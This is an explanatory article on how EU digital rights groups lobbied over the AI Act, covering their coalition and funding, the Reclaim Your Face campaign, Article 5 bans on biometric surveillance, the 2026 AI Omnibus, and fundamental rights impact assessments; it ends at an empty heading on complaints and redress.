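# Digital rights groups in Brussels and the EU AI Act

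## Who are the digital rights groups, and how did they try to shape the AI Act?

The AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed it in April 2021. From 2020, a coalition of digital rights, human rights and consumer groups lobbied to make the law stricter. They wanted it to ban more uses of AI, especially by police and border authorities, and to give people harmed by AI a way to find out and complain.

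The Act sorts AI systems by risk. Article 5 bans the practices in the strictest tier, such as social scoring. High-risk systems are legal but carry heavy duties. A system counts as high-risk either because it is part of a regulated product such as a medical device (Annex I) or because of its area of use, for example employment, education, law enforcement or migration (Annex III). Chatbots and deepfakes carry only transparency duties, and the Act leaves most other AI systems alone. During the negotiations, lawmakers added a separate chapter on general-purpose models such as OpenAI's GPT series.

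The AI Act places duties for high-risk systems on both the provider, which develops the system or puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it in its own work. If a software company sells an employer a program for ranking job applicants, the company is the provider and the employer is the deployer. Many of the groups' demands concerned deployers, because it is deployers, such as employers and police forces, that decide whom a system is used on.

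The European Parliament, whose members (MEPs) are elected by citizens, and the Council, made up of national ministers, both had to agree on the Commission's proposal. Parliament adopted its position in June 2023. The two then negotiated in trilogues, closed talks that include the Commission, and reached a political deal in December 2023. The EU published the Act on 12 July 2024, and its bans took effect on 2 February 2025. Most other rules followed on 2 August 2026, according to *AI Act* (2025), a regularly updated briefing by the European Parliament's research service. A 2026 amendment, the AI Omnibus, postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 for Annex III and August 2028 for Annex I.

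### The groups

European Digital Rights (EDRi) is a network with an office in Brussels. In 2025 it had 47 member organisations, 12 affiliates and 9 observers, and a staff of about 20, according to EDRi's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). The members include the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, and Panoptykon, a Polish foundation that works on surveillance. Under the rules in EDRi's *Our Network*, observers can join the network's discussions, but only members vote on its affairs.

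EDRi's members include Access Now, an international digital rights organisation, and the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), whose lawyers work on civic freedoms. Amnesty International is an observer, and AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin organisation that investigates automated decisions, does not belong to the network. A letter from EDRi, Access Now and ECNL comes from a network and two of its members, so counting the signatories somewhat overstates the number of independent groups behind it.

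Other groups came from outside digital rights and knew the people on whom authorities and companies use AI. The European Disability Forum pressed for accessibility requirements. PICUM, a platform for the rights of undocumented migrants, contributed evidence on technology in migration control. With EDRi, Access Now and the Canadian research group Refugee Law Lab, it coordinated the Protect Not Surveil campaign, which 200 organisations and academics joined.

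Such alliances were useful in the debate over emotion recognition, for example. Technology companies had claimed that software for reading emotions helps autistic people. Access Now and EDRi asked the European Disability Forum and the European Council of Autistic People about this, and both doubted that such software was needed or could work at all. The coalition included the autistic people's comments in its position on the Act, as the European AI & Society Fund's *Impact report* (2023) recounts.

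BEUC, the European federation of consumer organisations, worked partly apart from the coalition. It set out its demands in its own position paper, *Regulating AI to protect the consumer* (2021), and signed neither of the coalition's two big joint statements, although ANEC, which represents consumers in technical standard-setting, helped to draft the 2021 statement. In July 2023 BEUC issued its own recommendations for the trilogues and sided with Parliament against the Council on most points, as reported in Agence Europe's *AI Act, BEUC wants European Parliament's approach to prevail in interinstitutional negotiations*. BEUC (2023) focused more on the consumer market, and wanted rules for all generative AI and for emotion recognition aimed at consumers. BEUC has since moved closer to the other groups, and in April 2026 it signed a joint letter, published by ECNL (2026), with EDRi, Access Now,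 Amnesty International and AlgorithmWatch.

### The core group and its money

The groups did their day-to-day work through what they call the AI core group, which in 2025 consisted of 20 active EDRi members and some close allies. EDRi and Access Now jointly coordinated the coalition during the negotiations. Sarah Chander, then a policy adviser at EDRi, led the core group for three years.

Its members divided the law among themselves by subject and wrote amendments that a sympathetic MEP could table unchanged. By May 2022 they had published papers containing such amendments on remote biometric identification (recognising people at a distance by their faces or other bodily features), emotion recognition, the duties of deployers, and complaints. AlgorithmWatch wrote one on the public database of AI systems. It also pressed for rules on the environmental cost of AI, which few of the other groups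 prioritised.

This suited Parliament better than the Council. Groups told the European AI & Society Fund that the Council's decision-making was opaque and closed to them. That was a serious handicap because the exemptions they most disliked, for police and national security, came from the Council.

The European AI & Society Fund pools money from private foundations and pays for much of this work. Its first open call, in 2021, funded 16 organisations, including EDRi, Access Now, AlgorithmWatch, PICUM, Panoptykon and ANEC. These six were among the ten groups that drafted the coalition's first joint statement that year. By 2025 the Fund had 17 funding partners and supported 60 organisations, according to its *Annual report 2025*. Its *Grantee Database* lists a current two-year grant of €120,000 to EDRi that helps pay for the coordination group.

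EDRi's accounts show an income of €2.47 million in 2025, for all its work and not just AI. Foundations, including Stiftung Mercator, the Ford Foundation and the Open Society Foundations, gave 72% of it. Companies gave another 17%, and the largest single gift of the year, €250,000, came from Vodafone Germany. EDRi's policy, set out in *Funding*, caps corporate donations at 30% of its yearly budget.

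The groups worried more about depending on a few foundations than about donors influencing them. In *Making the AI Act work*, a study for the Fund, Hickok and Rotenberg (2023) found that the organisations had high-level expertise and cooperated well, but that there were substantial concerns about whether their resources would last into the Act's enforcement.

### What business and the groups wanted in 2020

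The Commission held a public consultation between February and June 2020, a year before it proposed the AI Act. The 1,216 contributions are the best early evidence of how far apart digital rights groups and the companies they lobbied against were. Political scientists later analysed 505 of them, leaving out private citizens, organisations from outside the EU and anonymous replies. Companies and business associations submitted about 40% of the 505.

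The researchers built two scores from the answers, each running from 1 ("not important at all") to 5 ("very important"). One averages the answers to six questions about worries, such as that AI may endanger safety or lead to discrimination. The other averages the answers to six questions about mandatory requirements, such as human oversight, record-keeping and good training data. They then used linear regression to estimate the average score of each type of organisation.

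| Type of organisation | Concern about AI | Support for mandatory requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Business | 3.92 | 4.18 |
| Academic and research | 4.39 | 4.54 |
| NGOs, including consumer groups | 4.60 | 4.72 |
| Others, such as trade unions and public authorities | 4.57 | 4.76 |

Businesses were less worried and wanted lighter rules. The differences were statistically significant but modest. Companies and NGOs were about half a point apart on mandatory requirements, and both were near the top of the scale. Technology firms did not differ significantly from other firms in how strict they wanted the rules to be. The gap between business and everyone else was wider in countries with a stronger commercial AI sector, where companies had more to gain from light rules.

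The organisations agreed partly because of the questions they were asked. Few organisations will tell the Commission that human oversight is unimportant, and none of the twelve questions asked whether a use of AI should be illegal. The organisations differed more in their written comments. PICUM wanted an outside body to check whether companies complied, while Digital Europe, the association of the digital industry, warned against burdensome requirements. The scores also record only what organisations wanted before a draft law existed, so they cannot show who later got what they wanted.

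### Three joint statements

In November 2021 the coalition set out nine demands for the Act. Ten organisations drafted the text and 115 signed it, including Amnesty International and a British union of app drivers. AlgorithmWatch published it as *Civil society calls on the EU to put fundamental rights first*. The signatories asked for full bans on practices including remote biometric identification in public spaces, emotion recognition, the prediction of future crimes and the profiling of migrants. They wanted every deployer of a high-risk system to carry out and publish a fundamental rights impact assessment, and to register its use of the system in a public database. They also wanted people affected by AI to have a right to an explanation and to a judicial remedy. Other demands covered accessibility, energy use and emissions, and restricting the bodies that write technical standards to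 purely technical matters.

The next big statement came as the trilogues were beginning, after ChatGPT had come out and the Council and Parliament had each adopted a version of the Act. EDRi's *Civil society calls on EU to protect people's rights* (2023) announced it on 12 July 2023 with the support of 150 organisations. The true number is slightly lower, because the list in Amnesty International's *EU Trilogues* repeats a few names, including ECNL's. Thirteen groups drafted the statement, including newcomers such as Amnesty International, ECNL and the Irish Council for Civil Liberties. ANEC had left the drafting group.

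The demands now came in three blocks. The first, on accountability and redress, repeated much of the 2021 list and added that public interest organisations should be able to lodge complaints themselves. The second dealt with the state. The groups asked for a ban on remote biometric identification "by all actors, without exception", whether live or from recordings, and for the removal of the Council's blanket exemption for national security. The third dealt with technology companies. The groups asked for clear obligations on providers of general-purpose AI, which the 2021 demands had not mentioned, and objected to a new clause that would let developers decide for themselves whether their systems were risky enough for the high-risk rules.

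On that clause, the coalition was now defending an approach it had once criticised. In 2021 the signatories called the Commission's method of assigning systems to risk categories in advance "dysfunctional", because the risk also depends on where and how someone uses a system. In 2023 they asked the negotiators to restore the Commission's "clear, objective" classification. The two positions can be reconciled, since a rigid list is still better for the groups than self-assessment by companies. But the change shows how much of the campaign's later effort went into keeping parts of the original proposal.

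The third document, Amnesty International's *EU's AI Act fails to set gold standard for human rights*, was published on 3 April 2024. It is an assessment by eleven named contributors from the coalition and has no list of signatories. It compares the three blocks of demands from July 2023 with the nearly final text of 6 March 2024. The contributors credited the coalition with persuading lawmakers to include impact assessments and to make deployers register, though only public deployers have to. They found the bans incomplete and full of loopholes, objected to the national security exemption and the separate treatment of migration, and blamed industry lobbying for the self-assessment clause, which remained in the text.

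### Access to the lawmakers

Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that investigates corporate lobbying, counted who had met the lawmakers during the negotiations. For *Byte by byte* (2023), it used the meetings that MEPs had registered by 12 October 2023 and whose descriptions mentioned AI. Of 277 such meetings that year, 185 (two-thirds) were with companies and trade associations, compared with 56% in the years 2019 to 2022. About one in ten were with civil society. The imbalance was greater at the top of the Commission, where 84 of 97 meetings on AI were with industry (ten of them with Google), twelve with civil society and one with academics.

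In its press release, Corporate Europe Observatory gave these shares as 66% and 86% and described the meetings as being "on the AI Act", although it had counted a broader set of meetings. The Observatory is a campaign group with a side in the dispute. It signed the July 2023 statement and wants lawmakers to keep Big Tech at a distance, as they do with tobacco companies. This doesn't make the count wrong, and the group published the underlying data on Parliament. But a tally of registered meetings leaves out unregistered ones and doesn't measure how much any meeting changed.

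The technology sector's yearly budget for lobbying the EU had reached €113 million, according to the Observatory, more than 40 times EDRi's entire income in 2025. Digital rights groups and technology companies both sent lawmakers ready-made amendments, but Meta sent its amendments in a 134-page table, with its preferred wording beside the positions of the three institutions.

The meeting figures are least useful for judging the influence of the groups' other opponents, the national governments, which took part in the negotiations and did not need to request meetings. On 10 November 2023, Germany, France and Italy halted the trilogue by refusing tighter rules for foundation models, the large models on which other AI products are built, according to Verfassungsblog's *BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act* (2023). France had its own start-up, Mistral AI, to consider, so commercial and national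 interests were hard to separate. Governments also insisted on wide exceptions for law enforcement and national security.

Digital rights groups remain dissatisfied with their access now that the Act is in force. The law provides for an Advisory Forum, with balanced representation of civil society, academia and industry, to advise the Commission. The Commission set it up in June 2026, nine months after applications had closed and too late for it to advise on the AI Omnibus. Non-profit organisations hold 36 of its 174 seats, according to ECNL's *Four things to know about the EU AI Act Advisory Forum* (2026).

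## How did Reclaim Your Face campaign, and what did the AI Act ban?

Reclaim Your Face was the public campaign against biometric mass surveillance, the campaigners' term for indiscriminate or arbitrarily targeted biometric monitoring of people in public spaces. The standard example is a network of street cameras that compares every passer-by with a police watch list. EDRi and its partners launched it with 12 groups in November 2020, five months before the Commission proposed the AI Act. By late January 2021 the campaign had over 30 organisations, more than half of them from outside the EDRi network, and had collected almost 14,000 signatures on a first, informal petition, according to EDRi's *ReclaimYourFace activates the public and civil society to ban biometric mass surveillance* (2021).

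### The petition

The campaign then started a European Citizens' Initiative (ECI), an official EU petition. If a million citizens sign an ECI, including a minimum number in each of at least seven member states, the Commission must meet the organisers and reply formally. The Commission registered this ECI on 7 January 2021. EDRi took the registration as recognition that the EU had the power to ban biometric mass surveillance, which many politicians and analysts had denied. Registration is weak evidence of that, since the Commission refuses an initiative on this ground only if the proposal is manifestly outside the Commission's powers.

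The organisers collected signatures from 17 February 2021 to 1 August 2022, longer than the usual 12 months because of the pandemic. They got 78,092, according to Reclaim Your Face's *How do we make a change?*. Almost 30,000 came from Germany. The total was less than 8% of what they needed, so the Commission never had to reply.

The campaign made its task harder by refusing to use targeted advertising on social media, because such advertising depends on the profiling it opposes. Only six of the 90 ECIs ever started had reached a million signatures, and all six had used targeted advertising, according to Reclaim Your Face's *Goodbye ECI, hello AI Act negotiations!* (2022). The campaign also had little money. The funding declared in Reclaim Your Face's *Why a European Citizens' Initiative?* adds up to about €47,000, nearly all of it from EDRi. ECI rules also require signatories to identify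 themselves, which is a lot to ask of people who worry about surveillance. Germans had to give their address and date of birth, and Italians had to give the number of an identity document.

The petition did better at building alliances. By the end, 76 organisations from 20 member states had joined, including a football supporters' association, a trade union federation and a group working for the rights of Roma and Sinti.

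### What the campaign can claim

Reclaim Your Face listed several national wins when its petition closed. The best-supported ones concern Clearview AI, an American company that built a face search engine from photographs collected online. Member groups took part in complaints to the Italian and Greek data protection authorities, and in 2022 each authority fined the company €20 million. The complaints led directly to the fines, although both authorities were applying existing data protection law.

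In Karlsruhe, the authorities dropped a plan for cameras that would flag conspicuous behaviour in the city centre after the local chapter of the Chaos Computer Club complained. In Portugal, a government proposal on video surveillance and facial recognition was withdrawn after EDRi and the campaign wrote to the main parties. The campaign may well have contributed, but its account shows only the order of events and doesn't rule out other reasons.

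Other items on the list owe less to Reclaim Your Face. Serbia withdrew a draft law on biometric video surveillance in September 2021, after a campaign by the SHARE Foundation that had begun two and a half years earlier, long before Reclaim Your Face. The list also includes the Italian data protection authority's April 2021 rejection of a live facial recognition system for the police, with no mention of anything Reclaim Your Face did to bring it about.

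In Brussels, the campaign claimed credit for the partial ban in the Commission's draft of April 2021, but the idea predated the campaign. *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021) recounts that a leaked version of the Commission's White Paper on AI contained a moratorium on facial recognition, which the Commission removed before publication. The White Paper came out in February 2020, nine months before the campaign launched. The campaign has a better claim to have influenced Parliament. In May 2022, after meetings with the campaigners and an open letter from 53 organisations, both MEPs leading on the Act backed a wider ban, and one of them, Dragoș Tudorache, promised to table the amendments himself.

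### The argument over a full ban

The campaign argues mainly that live facial recognition harms people the police are not looking for. To find one wanted person in a crowd, a live system has to scan every face, which makes everyone there a potential suspect. Knowing this, people may stay away from a demonstration or be careful about what they say there, a response known as a chilling effect. The groups also argue that surveillance does the most harm to people who already face discrimination. Reclaim Your Face's *New petition calls Europeans to unite for their future* gives the example of Como, where Italian authorities used biometric surveillance on migrant communities.

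The campaign rejected even narrow exceptions, such as searching for a kidnapped child, because they require the same equipment as mass surveillance. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius also point out that any authorised use means installing infrastructure that the authorities can later use for other purposes.

Police forces and several governments replied that live identification can save lives and that strict conditions can prevent abuse. In June 2023 the European People's Party, the largest group in Parliament, argued that every second counts in preventing a terrorist attack. The French government wanted to use remote biometric identification at the 2024 Olympics. Both examples come from Kieslich and Lünich (2024), *Regulating AI-Based Remote Biometric Identification*.

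Much of the disagreement is about what makes a search targeted. The police consider a search for one named person targeted because the system discards everyone who doesn't match, while the campaigners consider it mass surveillance because the system has to process everyone's face to check for a match. Both descriptions are accurate. Which matters more depends partly on how often live identification finds someone the police would otherwise have missed, and partly on how much one trusts the police to follow the conditions.

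Kieslich and Lünich surveyed 983 German citizens online between 19 June and 7 July 2023 to study how trust affects what people want from the law. Each person read one of four scenarios, in which the police used RBI either live or on recordings, and either to find criminals or to secure a public event. Respondents rated, from 1 to 5, their support for a ban, mandatory independent audits, and registration of the systems in a public database.

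The scenario made no significant difference to any of the answers, but perceived discrimination did. Each additional point on a five-point scale of perceived discrimination was associated with about half a point more support for a ban, about a quarter of a point more for registration, and a smaller increase for audits. People who trusted the police or AI were less keen on a ban, but their trust had no significant effect on support for audits or registration. Those who had heard of the AI Act were more in favour of a ban.

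This gives the groups some support, since they also wanted the same rule for live and recorded footage. But the researchers acknowledge that respondents may not have known the difference. The participants came from a volunteer panel that doesn't represent the German population, so the survey cannot show what share of Germans wants a ban. The researchers cite earlier work that found most Germans weren't thinking about AI ethics at all, which may also help explain the petition's failure.

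### From the Commission's draft to Article 5

The Commission's draft of April 2021 banned the police from using live remote biometric identification (RBI) in publicly accessible spaces, with exceptions for finding victims of crime, preventing attacks, and pursuing people suspected of crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least three years. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius pointed out that police could still run facial recognition on recordings, for instance to identify protesters afterwards, and that companies could still sell live systems to governments outside the EU. They also noted that the ban did not cover private companies or public bodies other than law enforcement, although data protection law already made it almost impossible for them to scan crowds unless a national law allowed it.

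In June 2021 two EU data protection authorities, the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor, called for a general ban on the automated recognition of human features in public spaces, in any context. This was close to what the campaign wanted. In October 2021 Parliament adopted a non-binding resolution calling for a ban on biometric mass surveillance.

Parliament's negotiating position of 14 June 2023 was the high point for the groups. It banned anyone from using live remote biometric identification in public spaces, without exceptions, and allowed its use on recorded footage only for serious crimes and with a court's permission. It also banned emotion recognition by police, border authorities, employers and schools. The Council had wanted to keep exceptions for the police, and it largely got them in the deal of December 2023.

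Under the final Article 5, in the Council of the European Union's text of the Act as adopted, police may use live RBI in public only where it is strictly necessary for one of these purposes:

- searching for specific victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation, or for missing people;
- preventing a specific, substantial and imminent threat to someone's life or physical safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack;
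- finding or identifying a person suspected of an offence listed in Annex II to the Act, if the offence carries a maximum sentence of at least four years in the country concerned.

The police cannot do any of this until their country passes a law permitting it. That law may allow fewer uses than the Act does, and a country that passes no law keeps the full ban. The police must then complete a fundamental rights impact assessment and register the system in an EU database. For each use they need prior authorisation from a court or an independent authority, which must check that the search is necessary, proportionate and limited in time, place and the people it covers. In an emergency they can start first, but they must request authorisation within 24 hours, and if it is refused they must stop and delete everything. They must also notify the market surveillance and data protection authorities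 of each use. Nobody may take a decision that harms a person based solely on the system's output.

These conditions are tighter than the draft's. The minimum sentence is higher, and the Commission must publish yearly reports on the use of live RBI. The reports partly address a criticism by Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius that the draft did not explicitly require anyone to disclose how many authorisations were issued. They will show how often police asked for permission and how often they got it, but need not show whether the searches found anyone.

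### Searching recordings

The groups did much worse on post RBI, the identification of people from recordings. Article 5 does not ban it, but the Act treats it as high-risk, and Article 26(10) sets conditions for police who use it to look for a suspect or a convicted person. They need authorisation in advance or within 48 hours, which an administrative authority may grant if a court can review its decision. Article 26(10) does not limit these searches to a list of serious crimes or set a minimum sentence for the offence.

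The Act also lets police make an initial identification of a potential suspect without authorisation, based on objective facts directly linked to the offence. This exception probably covers much of the everyday use. If a shop camera films a thief, police can run the face through a database without asking anyone. But the Act forbids untargeted searches with no link to a crime, a criminal proceeding, a threat of a crime or a missing person.

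In an April 2024 assessment published by Amnesty International, the coalition objected that mere suspicion of any crime would be enough, and that this was a lower threshold than data protection law already set. They were right that the Act doesn't require the crime to be serious. Their comparison with data protection law is less convincing, because Article 26(10) explicitly keeps the older EU rule on when police may process biometric data, so the stricter threshold still applies, at least on paper.

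Only the older rule applies for now, because the AI Omnibus postponed Article 26 and other high-risk rules to December 2027. Public authorities have until August 2030 to make systems already in use comply.

### The other surveillance bans

The Commission's draft did not ban predictive policing, emotion recognition, biometric categorisation or the scraping of facial images. The final Act bans each of them in part. *Prohibited AI Practices* (2025), an academic chapter on Article 5, credits digital rights groups, the data protection authorities and other EU bodies with an important role in safeguarding fundamental rights during the legislative process.

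| Practice | What the groups asked for | What Article 5 bans | What it leaves legal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive policing | A full ban | Predicting whether a person will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits | Support for a human assessment that already rests on objective facts linked to a crime; predictions about places |
| Emotion recognition | A full ban | Inferring emotions at work and in education | Medical and safety uses there; all uses elsewhere, including by police and border authorities |
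| Biometric categorisation | A comprehensive ban | Using biometric data to infer someone's race, politics, religion or philosophy, union membership, sexual orientation or sex life | Other categories, such as age; labelling or filtering of lawfully acquired data; some sorting of biometric data by police |
| Scraping of facial images | A ban on biometric capture in public spaces, including online | Building or expanding facial recognition databases by untargeted scraping of the internet or CCTV | Targeted collection; biometric data other than faces |

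The ban on scraping comes closest to what the groups wanted and targets Clearview AI's business model. The ban on predictive policing is probably the easiest to avoid. A police force can add one fact to a profile, such as an earlier arrest, and argue that the prediction no longer rests "solely" on profiling.

The table differs from the coalition's own assessment on biometric categorisation. According to the assessment, the Act bans both emotion recognition and biometric categorisation in workplaces and education but allows them for police and migration authorities. That is correct for emotion recognition, but the ban on categorisation applies everywhere, with an unclearly worded exception for police, so the groups gained more on categorisation than their assessment recognised.

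### Does a ban with exceptions legalise live RBI?

The coalition's contributors also argued that the Act "paves the way to legalise" some uses of live facial recognition for the first time in the EU. This is hard to defend as a statement of law, because Article 5 doesn't authorise any use by itself. Every use needs a national law, and governments could already pass such laws before the Act. In the annex to its own petition, the campaign asked for a ban because, it said, the EU's data protection rules for the police left member states free to permit biometric mass surveillance in national law. A government that wants to use live remote biometric identification now has to meet conditions that it did not face in 2020.

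The claim makes more sense as a political prediction. A minister who proposes live facial recognition no longer has to defend the idea from scratch, as they did before the Act, because they can copy into a bill a list of purposes that Parliament and the Council have approved. Whether the Act has this effect depends on how many countries pass such laws and whether they would have done so anyway. There is also pressure against such laws. In November 2021 the incoming German government promised to rule out biometric recognition in public spaces.

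### The bans in force, and the Hungarian test

The European Commission published its *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) two days after the bans took effect in February 2025. The guidelines explain how the Commission interprets each ban, but they do not bind courts or regulators. According to eucrim's *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, they describe the medical and safety exceptions for emotion recognition as narrow. In June 2026, the groups were still calling the safety exception opaque and asking lawmakers to close it.

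In March 2025, Hungary's parliament changed the law so that police could ban Pride marches and use facial recognition to identify people who attended a banned one. Attendees faced fines of up to 200,000 forints (about €500). Digital rights groups, including EDRi and ECNL, argued that this broke the AI Act. Attending a banned march is a petty offence, far less serious than the crimes listed in Annex II, so identifying marchers in real time would clearly be illegal.

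Police can still film a march and identify the participants later. If the delay is long enough, this counts as post remote biometric identification (RBI), which Article 5 does not cover. The conditions that Article 26(10) sets for post RBI did not yet apply. The case shows why the groups had insisted on the same rule for recordings as for live footage. A person deciding whether to join a march is unlikely to care whether the police will recognise them at once or the following week.

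At least 100,000 people attended Budapest Pride on 28 June 2025 despite a police ban. The police then announced that they would not pursue participants, which left the legal question open. Authorities have been able to enforce the AI Act's bans since August 2025, but the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* (2026) reports that no authority had announced any action under them a year after they took effect. It describes responsibility for enforcement as highly scattered.

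### The bans added in 2026

The AI Omnibus added two prohibitions to Article 5 that apply from 2 December 2026. One covers AI systems that generate or alter realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's explicit consent. The other covers child sexual abuse material. Lawmakers were responding to the spread of "nudification" apps, which turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes.

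The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026) prohibits providers from offering AI systems designed to produce the banned intimate images or child abuse material. It also prohibits them from offering systems that lack reasonable safeguards and foreseeably and reproducibly produce such material without significant technical modification. Deployers break the law only if they use a system to produce it. Cartoons fall outside the ban on intimate images, and the ban on child abuse material does not stop legitimate police investigations or safety testing.

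In EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint position with Access Now, Amnesty International, AlgorithmWatch, ECNL and others, the groups called the harms real and severe but criticised the ban on intimate images as potentially too broad. They feared that companies would filter too much, at the expense of sex workers, sexual health information and consensual adult content. They also thought the wording focused on body parts and identifiability when the issue was consent, and warned against holding providers liable merely because someone could jailbreak (trick or modify) a general-purpose system.

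The final text addresses some of these concerns. The ban applies only where consent is missing, and a provider with adequate safeguards does not break the law if one user gets around them. The worry about over-filtering is harder to dismiss, because a company unsure which safeguards count as adequate has a strong incentive to block more than the law requires.

The groups also objected to the procedure. Article 112 of the Act already provides for a yearly review of the bans, which would have allowed time to consult the people affected. Lawmakers instead added the new bans to a law that the Commission had presented as technical simplification. The groups saw this as a way to make a deregulatory package look protective, and noted that lawmakers had done nothing about emotion recognition by police and border authorities, or about the export of systems that are illegal in the EU. They urged MEPs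 to reject the whole law. On 16 June 2026 Parliament approved it by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, and put the "nudifier" ban in the headline of its press release.

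## What did the groups win on impact assessments, public registration and complaints?

The Act bans only a few practices and allows high-risk systems. The groups wanted every deployer of a high-risk system, public or private, to complete and publish a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) before each use, and to involve the people affected in the assessment.

The Commission's 2021 draft did not require a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA). It made providers manage the risks of their products, but a provider cannot foresee everything about the people its customers will use them on. In *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (2024), the legal scholar Alessandro Mantelero traces the FRIA to Parliament, whose version covered every deployer of an Annex III system except those running critical infrastructure. Parliament's version required deployers to write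 a detailed plan for reducing the harms they identified, and to consider the risks to marginalised and vulnerable people. They also had to involve representatives of the people affected, as far as possible, and give them six weeks to respond. Small and medium-sized companies could skip this consultation.

In September 2023, during the trilogues, more than 60 organisations defended Parliament's version in an open letter, Amnesty International's *The AI Act Must Protect the Rule of Law*. They pointed out that EU law already required very large online platforms to assess their risks, and argued that public authorities, including the police, should do the same for AI. They also wanted the findings to be public and open to feedback.

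The fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) stayed in the Act after the trilogues, but in a much reduced form. Under pressure from the Council and the Commission, Parliament dropped the mitigation plan and the consultation, and agreed to exempt most of the private sector.

### What Article 27 requires

Article 27 of the final Act requires public bodies, and private companies that provide public services such as education or healthcare, to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) of the Annex III systems they use, except in critical infrastructure. Other companies need a FRIA only if they use AI to judge people's creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance.

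Article 27 leaves out most private employers. A company that ranks job applicants with AI does not need a fundamental rights impact assessment, but a ministry using the same program does. The article also leaves out AI in Annex I products such as medical devices, even when a public hospital uses them.

Suppose a city office buys a program that scores housing benefit claims for likely fraud. Annex III covers AI that authorities use to grant, refuse or reclaim benefits, so the office must complete a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) before it first uses the program. The assessment has six elements, shown here with invented answers.

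| What the office must describe | What it might write |
|---|---|
| How it will use the system | The program scores every new claim. Investigators check the highest-scoring 5% and may suspend payment. |
| For how long and how often | Daily, for three years. |
| Who is likely to be affected | All claimants, especially single parents, migrants and people with irregular incomes. |
| The specific risks of harm to them | Families lose rent money because of a false alarm. The program flags migrants more often because past investigations focused on them. |
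| How people will oversee the system | Investigators see the reasons for each score and may not suspend a payment because of the score alone. |
| What it will do if the risks materialise, including internal governance and complaints | It restores payments within two days. A named manager can switch the program off. Claimants can complain to a separate team. |

The office can rely on earlier assessments of similar cases, including the provider's. It must update its own if any of these elements changes. It then reports the results to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act. It also registers its use of the program in a public EU database, with summaries of the FRIA and of the data protection impact assessment (DPIA), the older assessment that EU law requires for risky processing of personal data. A claimant or a journalist can read a summary, but has no right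 under Article 27 to see the full document.

The report to the authority is supposed to include a completed questionnaire based on a template from the AI Office, the Commission department that helps to enforce the Act. Deployers need the template because they have little experience to draw on. Lewis, Lasek-Markey and colleagues (2025) note in *ADAPT Centre Contribution on Implementation of the EU AI Act* that existing methods assess one right, or a group of related rights, at a time. A FRIA, however, has to cover any fundamental right the system might affect.

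### How well do the groups' complaints about the FRIA hold up?

In their April 2024 assessment, published by Amnesty International, the groups welcomed the FRIA but doubted that it would prevent violations. They objected that Article 27 makes deployers list risks without explicitly requiring them to judge whether those risks are acceptable or to prevent them. In the example, the city has to say what it will do if a risk becomes real, but by then a family may already have missed a rent payment.

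Mantelero instead reads the article as requiring a preventive assessment, because the assessment comes before deployment and deals with effects that the system "may produce". In his view, a risk "materialises" when a deployer designs a particular use of a system, not when someone suffers harm. He adds that a high risk to fundamental rights is never acceptable merely because the system is useful, although the law allows necessary and proportionate limits on rights.

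His reading of "materialises" is strained, since people normally use the word for a risk that has come true. The argument from fundamental rights is stronger. Discrimination law and constitutional rights bind a city office whatever Article 27 says, so an office that finds its program discriminates cannot lawfully carry on as before. But the groups complained that there was no explicit obligation, and they were right. An official filling in a form will answer the questions on it, and none of the six elements requires the official to consider whether the city should use the program at all.

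Weak penalties could make this worse. The Act sets no specific fine for breaching Article 27 and leaves penalties to each country. Mantelero warns that governments may exempt public bodies from fines, as some have done under data protection law, even though public bodies are among the main deployers that must carry out a FRIA.

The groups also complained, correctly, that the Act doesn't require anyone to consult the people affected. Mantelero agrees that this omission departs from best practice in impact assessment. Parliament's version would have required only modest consultation, but it would at least have given a tenants' association six weeks to tell the city what it had overlooked.

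Finally, the groups objected to secrecy. Police and migration authorities register their systems in a non-public part of the database, and deployers can avoid reporting a FRIA to the market surveillance authority for exceptional reasons of public security. The groups paid less attention to banks and insurers, which must complete a FRIA for credit scoring or insurance pricing. Private deployers do not have to register, so these companies' customers will not see even a summary.

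### When providers exempt themselves

A deployer needs a FRIA only if the system counts as high-risk, and Article 6(3) gives the provider a large say in that. A provider whose system falls in an Annex III area can declare it not high-risk if it poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. The system must also meet one of four conditions:

- it performs a narrow procedural task;
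- it improves the result of work that a person has already completed;
- it detects patterns in earlier decisions without replacing human judgement;
- it does preparatory work for an assessment.

A program that sorts job applications by language would probably be exempt from high-risk status. The city's fraud program would not, because a system that profiles people always counts as high-risk.

The September 2023 letter explained that if a provider wrongly exempts its system, the deployer's duties disappear too, so an authority could escape the FRIA because of a judgement made by the company that sold it the software. The exemption stayed in the Act, but providers must document their reasoning and register exempted systems in the public database. Lewis and colleagues say it is unclear who will check these self-assessments, but the database at least lets outsiders see which systems to question.

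In November 2025, the Commission proposed an AI Omnibus that would have ended registration for exempted systems. Authorities could still have asked providers for their documentation, but EDRi and its partners objected that authorities would not necessarily know which providers to ask. Parliament and the Council kept the registration duty, and ECNL's *AI Omnibus* (2026) credits civil society with stopping the proposal. The groups campaigned hard against it, but that doesn't show how much they influenced the two institutions.

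Lawmakers did shorten the register entry, so providers no longer have to list the countries where the system is available or summarise why they consider it not high-risk, although they must still name the condition they rely on. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the official text of the Omnibus, justifies this as more proportionate for systems that pose no significant risk. That reasoning assumes the provider has classified its system correctly, which the register is supposed to help people check. The change also saves providers little work, because they still have to write down their reasons.

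### Complaints and redress

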